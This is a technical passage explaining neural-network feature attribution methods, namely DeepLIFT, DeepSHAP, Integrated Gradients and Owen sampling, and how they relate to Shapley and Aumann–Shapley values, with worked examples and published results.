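DeepLIFT's original rules cover sums and functions of one input, but many networks also multiply input-dependent quantities together. Ancona and colleagues show that efficiency can then fail, using the function ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂). With a baseline of zeros and an explicand of (3, 2), both factors rise from 0 to 2 and the output rises from 0 to 4. If backpropagation uses the ordinary derivative of the product, each factor's multiplier is the other factor's value, 2. Each feature then gets 4, so the attributions add up to twice the change in the output. They also found that DeepLIFT failed to produce meaningful results on recurrent networks with gates that multiply signals.

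The two-player Shapley value provides a remedy. If a product ab has a baseline value of a′b′, each factor gets the effect of its own change plus half of the interaction:

$$R_a=b'\Delta a+\tfrac12\Delta a\,\Delta b,\qquad R_b=a'\Delta b+\tfrac12\Delta a\,\Delta b$$

In the example, each factor gets 2, which is also the exact Shapley value of each feature.

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain many such products. An attention layer multiplies "queries" by "keys" to compute weights, then multiplies the weights by "values", and all of these depend on the input. *Whatcha lookin' at?* (2019), which applies DeepLIFT to BERT, notes that these products complicate a method defined for simple feed-forward networks.

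The same difficulty affects layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older backward method closely related to DeepLIFT. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes two kinds of rules for handling it. Some treat the attention weights as constants and pass credit back only through the values, which leaves out the inputs' effect on those weights. Others also pass credit through the weights. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes rules of this second kind that split credit equally between multiplied factors.

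Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, extend DeepLIFT to VMamba, an image-recognition network that multiplies three input-dependent factors at each step. Their rule gives each factor its own effect, half of each two-way interaction and a third of the three-way interaction:

$$R_a=b'c'\Delta a+\tfrac12c'\Delta a\,\Delta b+\tfrac12b'\Delta a\,\Delta c+\tfrac13\Delta a\,\Delta b\,\Delta c$$

This is the exact three-player Shapley value of the product. They also derive a rule for layer normalisation, which divides a layer's values by their spread, and prove that the attributions for the whole network add up correctly.

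The MambaLIFT paper states, however, that the complete explanation is not a Shapley attribution of the network. One reason is the joining of layers, and another is the rule for convolutions, which gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the unit's total change. At the rule's strength setting of γ = 1, contributions of 4, 2 and −3 would become 8/3, 4/3 and −1. These still add up to 3, but the Shapley values are the original contributions, because a convolution is linear. In tests that replaced important pixels with the mean colour, MambaLIFT scored higher than Integrated Gradients and a relevance-propagation method for the same type of network. When blurred pixels were used instead, it had no clear advantage over the relevance-propagation method.

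### Speed and suitable uses

In their 2022 paper, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which uses the Rescale rule, is biased and does not guarantee implementation invariance. They argue that its speed justifies the bias, since in their tests it was at least ten times faster than the sampling methods. They also cite Sixt and colleagues, who found that many backward methods, with the exception of DeepLIFT, give attributions that do not depend on the weights of a network's later layers.

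They recommend the method for debugging models and for finding patterns that deserve closer study, especially when the model or the number of features is too large for slower methods. For high-stakes decisions, they advise using either a method that satisfies the axioms, run until it converges, or a model simple enough to interpret directly.

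## Averaging over many baselines

DeepLIFT compares the explicand with a single baseline, while an interventional Shapley value uses a background distribution. When Lundberg and Lee introduced Deep SHAP in 2017, they averaged the background inputs and ran DeepLIFT once, with the mean input as its baseline. In 2019, Chen and colleagues introduced a version of DeepSHAP that runs DeepLIFT separately for each baseline and then averages the attributions. They justified the change with a theorem about exact Shapley values.

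### The averaging theorem

Let D be a set of baselines, and let φ_i(x, x′) be feature i's baseline Shapley value for the explicand x and the baseline x′. The theorem states that the interventional Shapley value is the average of these values:

$$\phi_i(x,D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x'\in D}\phi_i(x,x')$$

For the proof, write v_{x′}(S) for the value of coalition S with the single baseline x′. The interventional value function is the average of these:

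$$v(S)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x'\in D}v_{x'}(S)$$

Substituting this into Shapley's formula, with W(S) for the weight on coalition S, gives a sum over coalitions of a sum over baselines. Both sums are finite, so we can swap them:

$$\phi_i(x,D)=\sum_{S}W(S)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x'\in D}\bigl[v_{x'}(S\cup\{i\})-v_{x'}(S)\bigr]$$

$$=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x'\in D}\;\sum_{S}W(S)\bigl[v_{x'}(S\cup\{i\})-v_{x'}(S)\bigr]$$

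The inner sum in the last line is φ_i(x, x′), which completes the proof.

The swap works because every coalition uses the same baselines with the same weights, which is the interventional assumption. Chen and colleagues' proof starts from the conditional expectations in the 2017 definition of SHAP and replaces them with interventional ones in its second line. The theorem does not hold for conditional Shapley values.

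Merrick and Taly published the same decomposition the same year, in *The Explanation Game* (2019). One of their examples shows how it works and why it needs the assumption. A company uses a model to score applicants for a job moving furniture. The model returns 1 for men who lift well and 0 for everyone else. Half of all applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who lift poorly and 10% are women who lift poorly. The explicand is a man who lifts well.

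| Baseline | Share of applicants | Being male | Lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, lifts poorly | 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Man, lifts poorly | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Man, lifts well | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The last row gives the interventional Shapley values, whereas the conditional values are about 0.028 and 0.472. When lifting is present, the conditional approach keeps only the applicants who lift well, all of whom are men like the explicand. When only being male is present, it keeps all the men and drops the women. The weights on the baselines therefore change between coalitions, so the sum over baselines cannot be moved outside the sum over coalitions.

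### Why the mean input is the wrong baseline

Lundberg and Lee listed two optional assumptions, that the features are independent and that the model is linear. A linear model's average output over many baselines equals its output at the average baseline. Using the mean input as the only baseline therefore assumes linearity, but neural networks are not linear.

Replacing several baselines with their mean can give the wrong average attribution, even for a model with one feature. Suppose f(x) = x², the explicand is 2, and the baselines are −1 and 1. By efficiency, the only feature gets the whole difference between the explicand's prediction and the baseline's, so its attribution is 4 − 1 = 3 for either baseline, and the average is 3. The mean of the baselines is 0, which gives an attribution of 4 − 0 = 4. The results differ because the model's average output over the baselines is 1, but its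 output at their mean is 0.

The two calculations agree for a linear model, because its Shapley values depend on the baselines only through their mean. With f(x) = 3x and the same inputs, the attributions are 9 for the baseline of −1 and 3 for the baseline of 1. Their average is 6, which is also the attribution for the mean baseline of 0.

With several features, using the mean baseline can give attributions that have the right total but are divided wrongly among the features. For example, the ReLU network from earlier, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃), outputs 0 and 6 at the baselines (0, 0, 0) and (4, 2, 0). It outputs 3 at both their mean, (2, 1, 0), and the explicand, (4, 2, 3). The attributions should therefore add up to zero whether we use the mean baseline or average the attributions over the two baselines.

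| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, averaged over both baselines | 1.58 | 0.83 | −2.42 |
| Exact, mean baseline | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| Rescale, averaged over both baselines | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| RevealCancel, averaged over both baselines | 1.5 | 0.75 | −2.25 |

With the mean baseline, no hybrid input turns the ReLU off, so the network behaves linearly. Some hybrids built from the zero baseline do turn it off, but using the mean baseline leaves them out. An efficiency check would not detect this because every row sums to zero.

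The third row shows that averaging over baselines does not correct DeepLIFT's bias. The theorem applies to exact baseline Shapley values, but DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT's approximations to them, so its bias is the average of DeepLIFT's biases over the baselines. Here Rescale is exact for (4, 2, 0), where only feature 3 differs from the explicand, so averaging halves its errors for (0, 0, 0). With other baselines, errors of opposite sign could also cancel.

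The mean input may also be impossible. In their survey of Shapley algorithms, Chen and colleagues give the example of a gender variable whose mean is half male and half female. Similarly, the mean applicant to the moving company would be 90% male and 50% good at lifting.

Shrikumar and colleagues had suggested averaging over several baselines for DeepLIFT before 2019, as a heuristic. Expected Gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients, also averages over baselines. The theorem gave a reason for doing so, based on Shapley values. Chen and colleagues note in their 2022 journal paper that the 2017 account of Deep SHAP was so brief that it is hard to know exactly how the method differed from DeepLIFT. They describe the 2017 method as the Rescale rule with an average baseline.

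### Dark pixels and older men

Chen and colleagues gave two demonstrations of how much the baselines can matter. The first uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained a convolutional network that classified 75.56% of the test images correctly, then explained its output for three pictures of black objects: a plane, a horse and an ostrich. They computed one set of attributions with an all-black image as the baseline and another with 1,000 random training images as baselines.

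The dark pixels made up much of the images and formed the objects, but they received very little attribution with the black baseline and a large share with 1,000 baselines. Chen and colleagues measured this by sorting the pixels into ten bands of brightness and adding up the absolute attributions in each band.

They call the effect bias, but it comes from the choice of baseline, not from error in estimating Shapley values. If a pixel is black in both the explicand and the baseline, replacing one value with the other changes nothing, so its exact baseline Shapley value is zero however much the network relies on it. More accurate computation would therefore not help, and the appendix to Chen and colleagues' preprint shows the same pattern for IME and Integrated Gradients. A grey or mean-coloured baseline would only move the problem to pixels of that colour. Averaging over 1,000 random photographs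 as baselines reduces the problem, because a black pixel differs from its counterpart in most of them.

The result looks more sensible to a person who can see that the horse is black, but with no correct attributions to compare it with, the demonstration does not establish how much the network used the horse's pixels. The three pictures were also chosen for their black objects, so they give little evidence of how large the effect is on typical images.

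The second demonstration uses a network that takes the 79 features of the health survey mentioned earlier and predicts death within 15 years. In the 2019 version, the explicand is a 67-year-old man. His age and gender account for most of his high predicted risk when he is compared with the general population, but when he is compared with men over 60, neither matters much, and Chen and colleagues remark that he may have no cause for concern.

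The 2022 version repeats this with a 74-year-old man and 1,000 baselines from each population. Gender gets no attribution when all the baselines are male, for the same reason that black pixels get none with a black baseline. Age matters less, and physical activity matters much more.

Neither explanation of the man's risk is wrong. Efficiency requires the attributions to add up to his prediction minus the average prediction for the comparison group, so changing the group changes the total divided among the features. Merrick and Taly therefore treat every attribution as a contrast with chosen reference inputs and advise users to decide on the contrast before computing anything. In the hiring example, being male gets an attribution of 0.05 when the comparison group is all applicants and 0.5 when it is women who lift poorly, with the same model.

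Chen and colleagues also propose a way to choose the comparison group automatically. They sort the training data into eight clusters by age and gender, then use the cluster closest to the explicand as the background. Patients cannot change their age or gender to lower their risk, so an explanation that focuses on other features may be more useful to them. Baselines from a similar group may also produce fewer implausible hybrids.

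To test the idea, they explained the predictions for a cluster of 1,137 men aged 62 to 75, then replaced the values of the features that had the largest attributions with the cluster's means. Attributions computed against the cluster predicted the effect on the output much better than those computed against the general population. This advantage is partly built into the test, because the replacement values and the better method's baselines came from the same cluster. The result confirms that the attributions fit the comparison with other older men, but not that this is the right comparison. Both demonstrations mainly illustrate that the choice of baselines can change an explanation. Neither measures how close DeepSHAP's attributions are to exact Shapley values.

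### The background set is itself a sample

Chen and colleagues point out that DeepSHAP has none of the variability of sampling methods "for a fixed background distribution". Running DeepSHAP twice with the same 100 baselines gives the same attributions, but drawing another 100 gives different ones. If the goal is to estimate the Shapley value for the whole population, the choice of baselines adds random error. Fixing the baselines, or the random seed that selects them, makes this error the same on every run but doesn't reduce it.

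Suppose we draw K baselines independently from the population, and let τ_i² be the variance of feature i's attribution from one baseline to another. DeepSHAP's result is the mean of K independent draws, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i)=\frac{\tau_i^2}{K}$$

In the hiring example, lifting gets 0.5, 1 or 0 depending on the baseline, with a standard deviation of 0.47. With 100 baselines, the standard error of its average is 0.047, about a tenth of the true value of 0.45. With 1,000 baselines, the standard error falls to 0.015.

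Users can estimate this error with almost no extra computation, since DeepSHAP already computes a separate attribution for each baseline. Merrick and Taly use the spread of such attributions to put confidence intervals around the average attribution. For DeepSHAP, the interval would cover only the error from sampling baselines, not DeepLIFT's bias.

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, measured the variance directly. They trained a small network to predict deaths in intensive care and explained its predictions for 13,476 admissions with DeepExplainer, the SHAP library's implementation of DeepSHAP. For each background size, they drew 100 sets from the training data. The table gives the variance of the absolute attributions across those sets, summed over all admissions.

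| Feature | 100 baselines | 500 baselines | 1,000 baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 153.31 | 22.16 | 11.21 |
| Heart rate | 26.71 | 8.85 | 5.20 |
| Platelet count | 325.33 | 49.46 | 23.21 |

Going from 500 to 1,000 baselines should halve the variance. In the study, the variance fell by a factor of between 1.6 and 2.5 for the 21 features. The fall from 100 to 1,000 baselines was less regular, at about fivefold for heart rate and fourteenfold for age, where the formula predicts tenfold.

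Rankings of the features by overall importance stabilised more slowly. Yuan and colleagues split each ranking into quarters and compared the quarters between pairs of background sets. The average overlap, where 1 means identical membership, rose from 0.868 with 100 baselines to 0.924 with 1,000. A stricter score, which also measures whether neighbouring features keep their order, was lower, rising from 0.432 to 0.644. The features at the top and bottom of the ranking were more stable than those in the middle.

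Even the top features for a single prediction can change between runs. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained a confident loan refusal twice with the same model and 100 background rows. One run ranked the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while the other ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest. They used KernelSHAP and permutation sampling, not DeepSHAP, and could not always hold the random choice of coalitions fixed, so some of the disagreement may come from the coalitions instead of the background.

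Chen and colleagues found in 2022 that 1,000 baselines gave consistent attributions, and they suggest that users check this by repeating the explanation with different sets of baselines. The SHAP library's documentation now recommends 100 random background samples as good and 1,000 as very good. With N samples, the variance falls as 1/N and the standard error as 1/√N, so moving from 100 to 1,000 samples divides the typical error by about 3.2. The documentation mistakenly says that the variance falls roughly as 1/√N.

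The documentation advises against using the whole training set because the computation grows in proportion to the number of baselines. With 1,000 baselines, DeepSHAP needs about 1,000 backward passes for each explicand. A backward pass usually takes at least as long as a run of the model, so the same time would usually allow at least 1,000 runs, enough to sample about 13 random orders of 79 features.

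Summarising the data with a few cluster centres, weighted by cluster size, reduces the computation. Hwang and colleagues found that this made repeated runs agree more closely, but the attributions could differ sharply from those computed with the full training set. One reason is that a cluster centre is a mean, so using one as a baseline repeats the error of the 2017 method on a smaller scale. For f(x) = x² and baselines of −1, 1, 9 and 11, using the centres 0 and 10 makes the attribution too large by 1, while using the overall mean of 5 makes it too large by 26.

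## Integrated Gradients and the Aumann–Shapley value

DeepLIFT's Rescale rule uses each unit's average slope between baseline and explicand. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in the 2017 paper that raised their objection to DeepLIFT, averages the slope of the whole network. It moves all the features together in a straight line from baseline to explicand, multiplies each feature's gradient by its change at each step, and adds up the results. In the limit of many small steps, this gives the Aumann–Shapley value, which can differ from the baseline Shapley value.

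### The formula and its computation

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here α is the share of the way from baseline to explicand. The attributions satisfy efficiency, which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. By the chain rule, the output changes along the line at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)=\sum_i(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

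Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives f(x) − f(x′) on the left and the sum of the attributions on the right. The function f must be continuous, but it may have kinks like those of a ReLU.

Integrated Gradients is implementation invariant because gradients depend only on the function a network computes. For the two equivalent networks to which Rescale gave different attributions, Integrated Gradients gives the same attributions, (1.5, −0.5), which are the exact Shapley values.

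In practice, a sum over m points on the line replaces the integral:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i\approx\frac{x_i-x'_i}{m}\sum_{k=1}^m\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\tfrac km(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}$$

Each point takes one forward and one backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, although a highly nonlinear translation network needed 100 to 1,000. The number of points needed does not automatically grow with the number of features, whereas a single random order in permutation sampling takes about 10,000 model runs for an image of 100 by 100 pixels.

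With too few points, the attributions add up to the wrong total. For min(1, x₁ + x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an explicand of (1, 1), both gradients are 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so each feature should get 1/2. With three points, at 1/3, 2/3 and 1, only the first has a nonzero gradient, so each feature gets 1/3 and the total is 2/3 instead of 1. With 21 points, the total is 20/21. Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to compare the total with the change in the output and add points if they differ. But the individual attributions can be wrong even when the total is correct, because errors in different features can cancel.

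### Splitting features into many small players

In 1974, Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley extended the Shapley value to games with infinitely many players, each of whom has a negligible effect alone. Sundararajan and Najmi explain the link to Integrated Gradients by dividing each feature's change from the baseline to the input being explained into m equal steps. They treat each step as a player and add up the Shapley values of a feature's steps to get its attribution.

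Take f = x₁²x₂ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an explicand of (1, 1). With whole features as players, neither raises the output alone, so each gets 1/2. Now cut both features into m steps. When one of feature 2's small players joins, x₂ rises by 1/m and the output by x₁²/m, where x₁ is the share of feature 1's players who have already joined. In a random order, the number K of those players is equally likely to be anything from 0 to m. Feature 2's m players together therefore get

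$$E\left[\left(\frac Km\right)^2\right]=\frac{2m+1}{6m}=\frac13+\frac1{6m}$$

and feature 1's players get the rest.

| Steps per feature | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (baseline Shapley value) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.583 | 0.417 |
| 10 | 0.650 | 0.350 |
| 100 | 0.665 | 0.335 |
| Limit | 0.667 | 0.333 |

Integrated Gradients gives the limit directly. Along the line (t, t), the gradient is 2t² for feature 1 and t² for feature 2, and these integrate to 2/3 and 1/3.

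The same thing happens for any smooth model. When many small players join in random order, about a share t of each feature's players has joined by the time a share t of all players has. Nearly every order therefore stays close to the straight line, and each small player's contribution is close to the gradient times the size of its step. The inputs between baseline and explicand form a box. The baseline Shapley value averages over paths along its edges, while Integrated Gradients follows its diagonal.

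### The comparison by Chen, Lundberg and Lee

Chen and colleagues' 2019 paper, which derives DeepLIFT's rules from Shapley values, discusses Integrated Gradients in only a few sentences. They mention that Integrated Gradients is connected to Shapley values, as is Generalized Integrated Gradients, which extends it to losses and mixed types of model. They write that the Integrated Gradients explanation "approaches the Aumann-Shapley value" and list two downsides. Integrating along a path "can be expensive or imprecise", and Aumann–Shapley values "fundamentally differ" from the SHAP values that Chen and colleagues want to approximate. They do not derive Integrated Gradients as an approximation to Shapley values, as they do for DeepLIFT, or state when Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree.

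The first downside depends on how many points the user can evaluate. As the number of points grows, the numerical sum approaches the exact integral, which equals the Aumann–Shapley value. More points don't fix the second downside, because the Aumann–Shapley value can differ from the Shapley value. How much this difference matters depends on the model, and an older result in game theory characterizes it precisely.

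### Owen's multilinear extension

In 1972 the game theorist Guillermo Owen found a way to write the ordinary Shapley value as an integral along a diagonal. Suppose that each feature i is present with probability q_i, independently of the others. The multilinear extension F is the expected value of the resulting coalition:

$$F(q)=\sum_{S\subseteq N}v(S)\prod_{i\in S}q_i\prod_{j\notin S}(1-q_j)$$

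If we fix all the probabilities except one, F is linear in the one that remains. Owen's theorem states that

$$\phi_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial q_i}(t,\dots,t)\,dt$$

The derivative is the expected marginal contribution of feature i when every other feature is present with probability t:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial q_i}(t,\dots,t)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}t^{|S|}(1-t)^{d-1-|S|}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

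The integral of t^s(1 − t)^(d−1−s) from 0 to 1 is s!(d − 1 − s)!/d!, which is the weight in Shapley's formula. We can also see this by giving each feature a random arrival time between 0 and 1. Sorting the times gives a random order, and when a feature arrives at time t, each of the others has already arrived with probability t.

For the running example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃) with a baseline of zeros and an explicand of (4, 2, 3), the division into teams gives

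$$F(q)=4q_1+2q_2-3q_1q_3-2q_2q_3+2q_1q_2q_3$$

Along the diagonal, its derivative with respect to q₁ is 4 − 3t + 2t². Integrating this from t = 0 to t = 1 gives 4 − 3/2 + 2/3 = 19/6, feature 1's exact Shapley value.

Owen's formula is Integrated Gradients applied to F, with a baseline of all zeros and an explicand of all ones. F(t, …, t) is the network's average output over random hybrids, in which each feature takes the explicand's value with probability t. Integrated Gradients applied to the network itself replaces this average with the output at the average hybrid, x′ + t(x − x′). In the ReLU network at t = 1/2, the eight hybrids are equally likely and their average output is 2, while the output at the average hybrid, (2, 1, 1.5), is 1.5. The 2017 version of Deep SHAP made a similar substitution when it replaced many baselines with their mean.

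### Estimating the integral by sampling

*A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (Okhrati and Lipani, 2020) turns Owen's formula into an estimator called Owen sampling. For evenly spaced values of q from 0 to 1, it draws random coalitions that include each feature with probability q, then measures every feature's marginal contribution to each coalition. As printed, the algorithm can add a feature that is already in the coalition, which would double that feature's value, so an implementation needs to remove the feature from the draw first. A second version, halved Owen sampling, covers only values of q up to 1/2 and uses each coalition together with its complement.

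They tested Owen sampling and its halved version on a small network that predicts credit card default from 15 features, few enough to compute exact Shapley values. With 2,000 samples for each of 50 customers, the mean squared error was 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ for permutation sampling, 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ for Owen sampling and 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the halved version. The permutation sampling in this test did not pair each order with its reverse, which could account for much of the halved version's lead. In the ReLU network, spacing q evenly lowers the variance of feature 1's contribution only from 1.14 to 1.03 per draw. Also averaging each draw with its complement lowers the variance to 0.20, close to the 0.22 from pairing each order with its reverse.

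In *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026) point out that the original Owen sampling is biased. One cause is that the algorithm sums over a grid of q values from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/Q, which has Q + 1 points, but divides by Q. For a linear model, this makes every attribution too large by a factor of 1 + 1/Q, an error of 0.1% at Q = 1,000. Drawing q at random for every sample, as *DU-Shapley* (2023) describes, removes the bias and makes every coalition size equally likely, as in permutation sampling.

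Liu and colleagues keep a fixed grid but integrate with Simpson's rule, which fits parabolas through the points. They need no sampling at q = 0 and q = 1, where the coalition is empty or contains all the other features. Between the ends, they stratify the sampling by coalition size. In the ReLU network, the derivative for feature 1 is 4 at t = 0, 3 at t = 1/2 and 3 at t = 1. Simpson's rule gives (4 + 4·3 + 3)/6 = 19/6, the exact value. The rule is exact for polynomials up to the third degree, so it adds no error if interactions involve at most four features. In larger problems, the value at each interior point still has sampling error.

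### When the two values agree

Six years before Integrated Gradients was published, Sun and Sundararajan (2011) showed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* that the baseline Shapley value and the Aumann–Shapley value agree for every baseline and explicand if and only if the model is the sum of a multilinear function and functions of single features. A multilinear function can multiply different features together but cannot raise any feature to a power above one, so x₁x₂ + 3x₂x₃ is multilinear and x₁²x₂ is not.

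One direction follows from Owen's extension F. If each feature i moves a share q_i of the way from baseline to explicand, the output of a multilinear model is a multilinear function of q that equals v(S) at the corner of the box for each subset S. Only one multilinear function has those corner values, so the output is F. The output at the average hybrid therefore equals the average output over the hybrids, and the two integrals are the same. The methods still agree when functions of single features are added, because both give each feature the whole change in its own function.

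For x₁x₂ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an explicand of (a, b), Integrated Gradients gives feature 1

$$a\int_0^1 tb\,dt=\frac{ab}2$$

Feature 2 gets the same amount, and Shapley values also split the total equally. With a baseline of (r₁, r₂) and an explicand of (s₁, s₂), both methods give feature 1 the amount (s₁ − r₁)(r₂ + s₂)/2. The methods differ for x₁²x₂, where the earlier calculation gave (2/3, 1/3) for Integrated Gradients and (1/2, 1/2) for Shapley.

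For two features, Sun and Sundararajan prove the other direction by comparing the two halves of the rectangle between baseline and explicand. Let U be the half where feature 2 is further along than feature 1, and L the half where it is behind. If f₁₂ is the mixed second derivative, which measures how strongly the features interact at each point, their calculation implies that

$$\mathrm{IG}_2-\phi_2=\frac12\left(\int_U f_{12}-\int_L f_{12}\right)$$

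For x₁²x₂, the mixed derivative is 2x₁, which integrates to 1/3 over U and 2/3 over L. Half the difference is −1/6, which matches the gap between x₂'s Integrated Gradients attribution of 1/3 and its Shapley value of 1/2. The integrals over U and L are equal for every rectangle only if the mixed derivative is constant, but they can be equal for a particular explicand. For example, for x₁²x₂² and an explicand of (1, 1), both methods give each feature 1/2 by symmetry.

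For a smooth model, the two values are also close when the explicand is near the baseline. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) shows that, up to second-order terms, Integrated Gradients gives each feature its own effects and half of each pairwise interaction. A second-order formula contains only products of two features and squares of single ones, so it meets Sun and Sundararajan's condition. Any disagreement therefore comes from third-order terms. If both features of x₁²x₂ rise from 1 to 1 + h, the two values differ by h³/6. At h = 0.1, the output rises by 0.331 and the difference is less than 0.0002. This argument does not apply across the kinks of a ReLU network.

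### Integrated Gradients and the Rescale rule

For one nonlinear unit on a linear sum, y = g(h) with h = Σw_i x_i, Integrated Gradients and Rescale are identical. The sum h moves at a constant rate along the line, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=w_i(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 g'\bigl(h'+\alpha(h-h')\bigr)d\alpha=w_i(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{g(h)-g(h')}{h-h'}$$

The right-hand side is the Rescale formula, so both methods give (4, 2, −3) in the running example instead of the exact Shapley values. The results differ because two of the hybrids in Shapley's formula lie in the region where the ReLU is off, and the line from baseline to explicand never enters that region. Like Rescale, Integrated Gradients can have an arbitrarily large error on ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

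By linearity, the two methods also agree on any network with one layer of such units and a linear output. They can differ once one nonlinear unit feeds another:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1),\qquad y=\mathrm{ReLU}(z+x_2-1)$$

With a baseline of (0, 0) and an explicand of (2, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1. Changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0, so each feature has an exact Shapley value of 1/2.

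Rescale starts at the outer unit, whose input rises from −1 to 1 and whose output rises from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1/2. Since z and x₂ each rise by 1, each gets an attribution of 1/2. The inner unit's only input is x₁, so x₁ receives all of z's share, and Rescale's attributions are exact.

Integrated Gradients follows the line (2t, t). The inner unit turns on at t = 1/2, and the outer unit turns on when 3t − 2 becomes positive, at t = 2/3. Both gradients are 1 from there to the end of the line. Feature 1 moves by 2/3 and feature 2 by 1/3 over that last third, so the attributions are (2/3, 1/3).

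The methods differ because z stays at 0 for the first half of the line and then, when the output responds, rises twice as fast as x₂. Rescale uses only the values of z at the two ends. This happens to favour Rescale here, but for one of the two equivalent networks discussed earlier, Integrated Gradients was exact and Rescale was not.

### Expected Gradients

Integrated Gradients depends on its baseline just as a baseline Shapley value does, and users can again average over a background distribution D. With 1,000 baselines and 50 points on each line, this takes 50,000 gradients. Expected Gradients, from *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), turns both averages into one expectation:

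$$\mathrm{EG}_i=E_{x'\sim D,\ \alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

For each gradient, the method draws one baseline from D and one random point on the line from it to the explicand, so a thousand gradients can cover a thousand baselines. It was designed for training networks with penalties on their attributions, where it was about ten times as efficient as earlier approaches.

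The sampled estimate is unbiased for the average of Integrated Gradients over D, so its error comes from variance rather than from a coarse grid. Its attributions sum to the prediction minus the average baseline prediction only in expectation. For f(x) = x² with an explicand of 2 and baselines of −1 and 1, the correct attribution is 3. A single gradient sampled on the line from −1 can give an estimate anywhere from −6 to 12. Over both baselines, the standard deviation of a single-gradient estimate is about 3.7, so averaging 1,000 of them leaves a standard error of about 0.12. One gradient at the midpoint of each line would give exactly 3 here. Random points are more useful when there are many baselines, since a regular grid on every line would take too many gradient evaluations.

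As the number of samples grows, Expected Gradients converges to an average of Aumann–Shapley values. For a model such as x₁²x₂, this average generally differs from the interventional Shapley value.

### The case for each target

Sundararajan and Najmi compare the two values by their axioms. Both satisfy efficiency, linearity, dummy and symmetry, and neither changes under an affine rescaling of a feature, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but they differ on one further axiom.

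The baseline Shapley value satisfies demand monotonicity. This property requires that if the output never falls when a feature rises, then raising that feature in the explicand must not lower its attribution. Integrated Gradients violates this for min(x₁, x₂). With a baseline of zeros and an explicand of (2.9, 3), it gives feature 1 all 2.9 units, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the line from the baseline to the explicand. If x₁ rises to 4, x₂ becomes the smaller input and feature 1's attribution drops to 0, while its Shapley value rises from 1.45 to 1.5.

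Integrated Gradients satisfies proportionality. If the model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the attributions are proportional to the features' values. For (x₁ + x₂)³ and an explicand of (5, 1), Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1. The baseline Shapley values are 170 and 46, which Sundararajan and Najmi find slightly less principled. The Shapley result also depends on how the data are divided into features. Replacing x₁ with five inputs of 1 makes all six inputs equal, so each gets 36 and the five together get 180 instead of 170.

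Shapley values have an advantage over Integrated Gradients when the scale of a feature is arbitrary. Sun and Sundararajan note that Shapley values stay the same under any change of scale that preserves order, such as taking logarithms. Integrated Gradients attributions can change under such a rescaling. For example, if a modeller replaces x₁ in x₁²x₂ with u = x₁², the model becomes ux₂ and the Integrated Gradients attributions at (1, 1) change from (2/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2).

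The methods also run the model on different inputs. When a photograph is compared with a black baseline image, Integrated Gradients uses darker versions of the photograph, while Shapley values require images that mix black and original pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that these mixed images could distort the attributions because they are unlike anything in the training data. With categorical features, Integrated Gradients can be the method that uses unrealistic inputs, since a point halfway between the codes for two categories may have no meaning.

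The uniqueness results come from economics, where the problem is to share a cost among users who each add to it. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) points out that cost shares are never negative, whereas attributions can be, so the theorem in the 2017 paper does not carry over directly. Sundararajan and Najmi connect the two problems by writing any model with bounded derivatives as the difference between two non-decreasing functions.

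The axioms do not determine which target is better. For min(x₁, x₂) with an explicand of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to feature 1, which limits the output, while Shapley attributes 1/2 to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between them somewhat subjective. Sundararajan and Najmi discuss the same function at (5, 1) but report Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5. The Shapley formula gives 1/2 each, so their interpretation that feature 2 lowers the minimum does not apply.

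### Finer grids and OperatorSHAP

The splitting argument has a practical counterpart in models whose inputs are measurements on a grid. For example, a neural operator can predict a fluid's motion from its starting state, and the same model accepts 128 grid points or 1,024. If each grid point is a player, a finer grid adds players to the game. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to Shapley values as the grid gets finer.

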